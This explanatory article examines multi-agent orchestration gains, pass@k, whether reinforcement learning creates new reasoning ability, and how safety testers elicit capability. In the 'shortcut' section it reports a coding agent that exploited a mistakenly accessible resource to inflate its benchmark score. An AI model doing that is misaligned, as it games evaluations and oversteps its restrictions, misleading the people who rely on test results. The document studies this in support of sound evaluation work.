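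Anthropic estimated that on BrowseComp, five Opus 5 agents were 5.6 times as fast as the single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens, and ten were 5.9 times as fast. Doubling the team saved very little time. Five agents dividing up a fixed amount of work could be at most five times as fast as one, so either the team did different work, perhaps because one agent found the answer early, or the estimate leaves something out. Anthropic calculated each agent's time from its token counts and tool use, then took the slowest agent's total. If that total excludes the time agents spent waiting for each other's messages, the real speed-up was smaller.

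Anthropic also tested teams on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the database SQLite. A team of five agents, each with its own copy of the project, was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching an average test pass rate of 60%. The team with a lead and subagents was slower than this one for most of the run but finished with the highest score. Both teams used more tokens than the single agent to reach the same score.

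Someone who can wait could instead let one agent keep working. In a separate ProgramBench test, a single Opus 5 agent worked for up to five sessions, each starting from the previous session's code with a new limit of 1 million tokens. It passed 83% of the tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Five sessions in a row have the same total token limit as five agents working at once, so they would make a good baseline for judging whether a team writes better programs or only writes them sooner.

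## What does a gain from orchestration show about the model itself?

A gain from orchestration shows that a model can help produce a better result than it did in a single call, but not that it had the better answer all along. The extra points may come from ability that the single call failed to draw out, or from more computation, tools, tidier answers or a flaw in the test. Researchers can distinguish most of these causes with the right controls, but few studies of multi-agent systems have run more than one or two.

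A single-pass score measures one model with one prompt on one attempt. A better harness can raise that score without any change to the model, as when o3-mini went from 39% to 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Even the higher score reflects only the best harness found so far. A system's score also includes contributions from outside the model, such as a search engine, a program that runs tests, or other models. GPT-5's 72.8% as leader of Orchestra-o1 is a system's score because GPT-5 could delegate parts of the work to other models.

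A July 2026 review of ability measures by the evaluation group METR describes a model's score as a curve that depends on the money, tokens or time used. Any test with a fixed budget measures one point on that curve, and orchestration may simply move the model further along it.

### Rival explanations and their controls

| Possible source of the gain | Control | The explanation gains support if |
|---|---|---|
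| Ability the single pass failed to draw out | A plain chain-of-thought prompt, and the best of *k* single passes | the prompt recovers the gain, or right answers already appear among the samples |
| Extra computation | One agent with the team's budget | the single agent catches up |
| Information from tools or a checker | One agent with the same tools and checker | the single agent catches up |
| Repaired answer formatting | The same format instructions for both, with strict and lenient grading | the gain shrinks when the grader accepts any format |
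| An unintended shortcut | A locked environment | the gain disappears |

These controls overlap, because taking the best of *k* samples also uses about *k* times as much computation as one pass, so it cannot separate hidden ability from extra computation. It also requires someone who knows the right answer to pick it out, whereas a team usually has to choose without that help. The most informative comparison gives one agent the same budget, tools and format instructions as the team, in the same locked environment. Any remaining gain comes from how the agents are arranged, or from chance.

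Formatting can dominate a result. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics. They graded its answers both strictly, requiring a correct answer inside a prescribed marker, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. The share of answers with the marker rose from 9.2% to 53.3%.

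Du and colleagues then found that most of the features training had strengthened inside the model governed layout, such as breaks between steps. Artificially strengthening the same features in the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2%, slightly more than training had. Much longer training also improved the reasoning, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. This experiment concerned training, but a team whose last agent rewrites the answer in the required form could also raise its strict score without reasoning better.

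### The list applied to o3-mini's medical result

MDAgents raised o3-mini's bare score by 7.2 points, but a plain chain-of-thought prompt raised it by 5.0, so most of the gain did not need a team. Some of the gain may come from repaired formatting, given the probable software fault on MMLU-Pro. Grading the same responses both strictly and leniently would show whether it does.

The cause of the remaining 2.2 points is harder to identify. Tools are an unlikely explanation because none of the four steps in MDAgents supplies outside information, and without tools the agents had little opportunity to take a shortcut. Extra computation could still explain the gain, since nobody gave a single o3-mini agent as much computation as the team had.

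The best of *k* samples would reveal little here, because lucky guesses inflate it on multiple-choice questions. The result therefore shows that prompting o3-mini with only the question understated what it could do, but it is weak evidence of any ability that only a team can bring out.

### The chance that one of several samples is right

The standard measure of what a model can reach with repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

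pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@64 of 96%. Researchers do not know *p*, so they draw a larger number of samples, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one correct answer:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

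Researchers compute pass@k for a whole benchmark by averaging it over the problems. A model that is more accurate on one attempt can therefore score lower when both models get many attempts. In the invented example below, model A solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Model B solves 70 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 30.

| Invented example | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
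|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10.0% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Model B | 42.0% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Model B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. Model A can solve more problems if something can identify its rare correct answers, as a set of tests may do in programming. Without such a checker, pass@k overstates what a system can deliver. The four-model team, for example, had a right answer available on 95.5% of questions but chose a right answer on fewer of them.

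### Does reasoning training add ability or reliability?

Crossing curves like these started a dispute about reasoning models themselves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128.

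In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written those solutions themselves. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise pass@k across the whole range of k.

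If they are right, reasoning training and repeated sampling both make a model more likely to produce a solution it could already find. Training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and sampling adds more attempts. This overlap could help explain why reasoning models often gain less from a team.

#### Lucky answers

However, a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a sample as correct only if its answer was right and a separate model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model with 32 billion parameters, outperformed its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had scored the same trained model on its answers alone and found that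 its base model overtook it.

Lucky answers probably do not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions it had rarely solved, and found at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed because a program has to pass every test.

Wen and colleagues offer a proof that rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. That assumption is reasonable, but the proof doesn't show whether any of the reasoning is new to the model.

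#### Why rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The usual training method samples a small group of solutions to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If every solution fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. Its pass@256 is then 92%, but a training group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 92% of the time. Training on other problems also makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can stop producing the rare solution before training rewards it. Zhou reduced the losses by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems. Narrower coverage therefore results from how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable effect of reinforcement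 learning.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two ways to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and no model invented a new method. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator that sends each problem to a suitable agent makes much the same choice from outside the model.

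#### Where training does add solutions

Several later studies did find that models learned to solve new problems, usually when the training supplied something extra. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a small number of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, and then trained them as usual. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the base models' average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. As with distillation, some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

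Models can sometimes learn to solve new problems without a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports sudden success on families of problems that the base model had never solved in its sampled attempts. The training first gave partial credit, then rewarded only complete success. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model had already learned the component skills. When the model had instead memorized the combined task, its advantage over the untrained version disappeared by *k* = 32.

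Tools also seem to matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each one. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to identify the director before it can search for the nationality, and no number of attempts with a single search can replace that second step. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where search was available.

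| Type of problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Searches that depend on each other | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the last row as a real expansion of ability, but the numbers are small. If training had no effect and every change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The two search categories together have ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, had three gains and three losses, so even 64 attempts leave some noise.

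The most recent reply, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), covers longer tasks. It found that trained agents beat their base models at every *k* tested, as long as each attempt allowed enough turns. With few turns, the lead shrank and sometimes reversed.

Training mainly improved the agents' ability to recover from errors, which a checking loop outside the model also provides. It did not improve their choice of individual actions overall. Given the same situation, the trained model chose a better next step than the untrained model in 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

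*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities only when it is combined with search, interaction or new information. That fits most of these results. But the results come from experiments on small or medium-sized open models, so they cannot show how much ability reinforcement learning added to a model such as o3-mini or GPT-6.

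The same distinction applies to orchestration. Voting among samples can only select answers the model already produces. A team that searches the web or runs its own programs can reach answers that no number of single passes would produce, but that ability comes from the model and its tools together.

### A score that depended on a shortcut

A large gain can also be unrelated to the skill a test is meant to measure. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) asked coding agents to add 20 features to an existing web application, with 60 runs per model. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 7 runs at its default reasoning effort and 22 at maximum effort. Longer thinking seemed to have tripled its score to 37%, which would have put it in second place.

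The transcripts showed that in 22 of the 60 runs at maximum effort, the agent had got outside help with the task through a resource left accessible by mistake. Those runs accounted for 14 of its 22 successes. Kryukov and colleagues closed off the resource, tightened the other restrictions and repeated the test. The agent then succeeded in 7 runs at default effort and 10 (17%) at maximum effort.

The two sets of runs agree fairly well once we account for the shortcut. In the original test, the agent completed 8 of the 38 runs (21%) in which it did not use the resource. The benefit of greater effort fell from 25 points to 5, a difference of three runs that could easily be chance.

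This test used single agents, but a team takes more actions and so may have more chances to come across a flaw of this kind. The higher score reveals little about DeepSeek's programming skill, but it shows that the model could find and exploit a gap in its restrictions, which matters a great deal for safety.

The investigation also found an error that lowered scores. Before grading, the software restored the application's original tests, and some of these failed because the new feature had correctly changed the behaviour they checked, so a complete feature could receive no credit. Kryukov and colleagues corrected the error and regraded all the earlier runs.

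### Why safety testers try to get the highest score

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. It matters in safety testing because testers want to know what a determined user could get out of an AI system, and a score that is too low can be dangerous. A buyer is more interested in how the system will perform in ordinary use.

For a safety tester, a multi-agent system is one way to find out what a model can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques that include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and teams whose members criticize or debate one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would.

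Changing the reasoning effort alone can change the conclusion about what a model can do. In the Rails test, GPT-5.6 Luna completed none of its 60 runs at medium effort but completed 16 at maximum effort. A tester who had stopped at medium effort would have concluded that the model could not do these tasks.

The token budget can matter as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In a set of narrow cybersecurity challenges, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens.

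AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on its cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from larger budgets, so a fixed budget also made progress look slower than it was.

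More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Checking also gave teams an advantage in the Olympiad experiments, where the verifier's reports made repeated attempts much more useful.

### How much does a better harness matter?

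Testers also have to choose a harness. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's methods, argues that METR understated what the models of late 2025 could do because it did not run them in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It attributes much of that year's practical progress to those tools.

METR (2026) tested this in February. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in METR's simple loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resampled comparisons. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5% of resampled comparisons. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. However, METR's tasks run without a human user, while people mostly use these tools interactively, so the critique may still be right about everyday programming.

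Triframe, the harness that METR used for GPT-5, is a small multi-agent system. Before each action, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR originally built it for o1-preview. Its preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, while Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop. If that holds up, testers cannot assume that one harness will get the best performance from every reasoning model.

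A model can fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use. A model may be able to do a dangerous task that it refuses, and a broken tool can make a capable agent fail.

For all these reasons, testers usually treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. That holds only if the successes are genuine. A score can also be too high, as the Rails result shows, and picking the best score from many harnesses tried on a small set of tasks can inflate it too. Testers need to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

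A lower bound on a model's abilities also cannot prove that the model is safe, because a better harness may appear after the test. Developers often know the most about what else a model could do. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation technique. METR also estimated a rough upper bound by projecting the recent pace of progress six months ahead, assuming no surprising breakthrough.

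### Should thresholds apply to models or to systems?

Some rules depend on how much computation went into a model's training. The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk tier to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers and testers also use ability thresholds, such as whether an agent can match what a person achieves in 8 or 40 hours.

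The first argument for applying thresholds to models is that once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone can build a new system around the model. Restrictions in the company's own product offer no protection against such systems. A model is also a more stable target for testing than a harness, which engineers may change every week. One evaluation can cover thousands of products that use the same model, and a regulator can check a training-computation threshold before any of those products exist.

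The case for applying thresholds to whole systems is that models act only as part of one. The same weights can have a time horizon of 2 hours or 14, depending on the budget. Access to tools, permission to use them and monitoring also affect the risk. A threshold based on the size of single models can also fail to account for what a team of smaller ones can do. For example, the team led by a thinking 8B orchestrator solved as many GAIA tasks as a single 32B agent. However, nobody can test every possible system, and a user may rearrange one after it has passed.

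The two approaches work better together. An ability threshold can apply to the model if testers measure the model's ability inside the strongest systems they can build and report the token budget. Rules about permissions and monitoring can apply to each system in use. According to AISI's protocol, attackers differ in skill and in how much computation they can afford, so testers can choose budgets to match the attackers they are concerned about. Testers need to revise these budgets regularly, because more people will be able to afford a run of 50 million tokens as prices fall.
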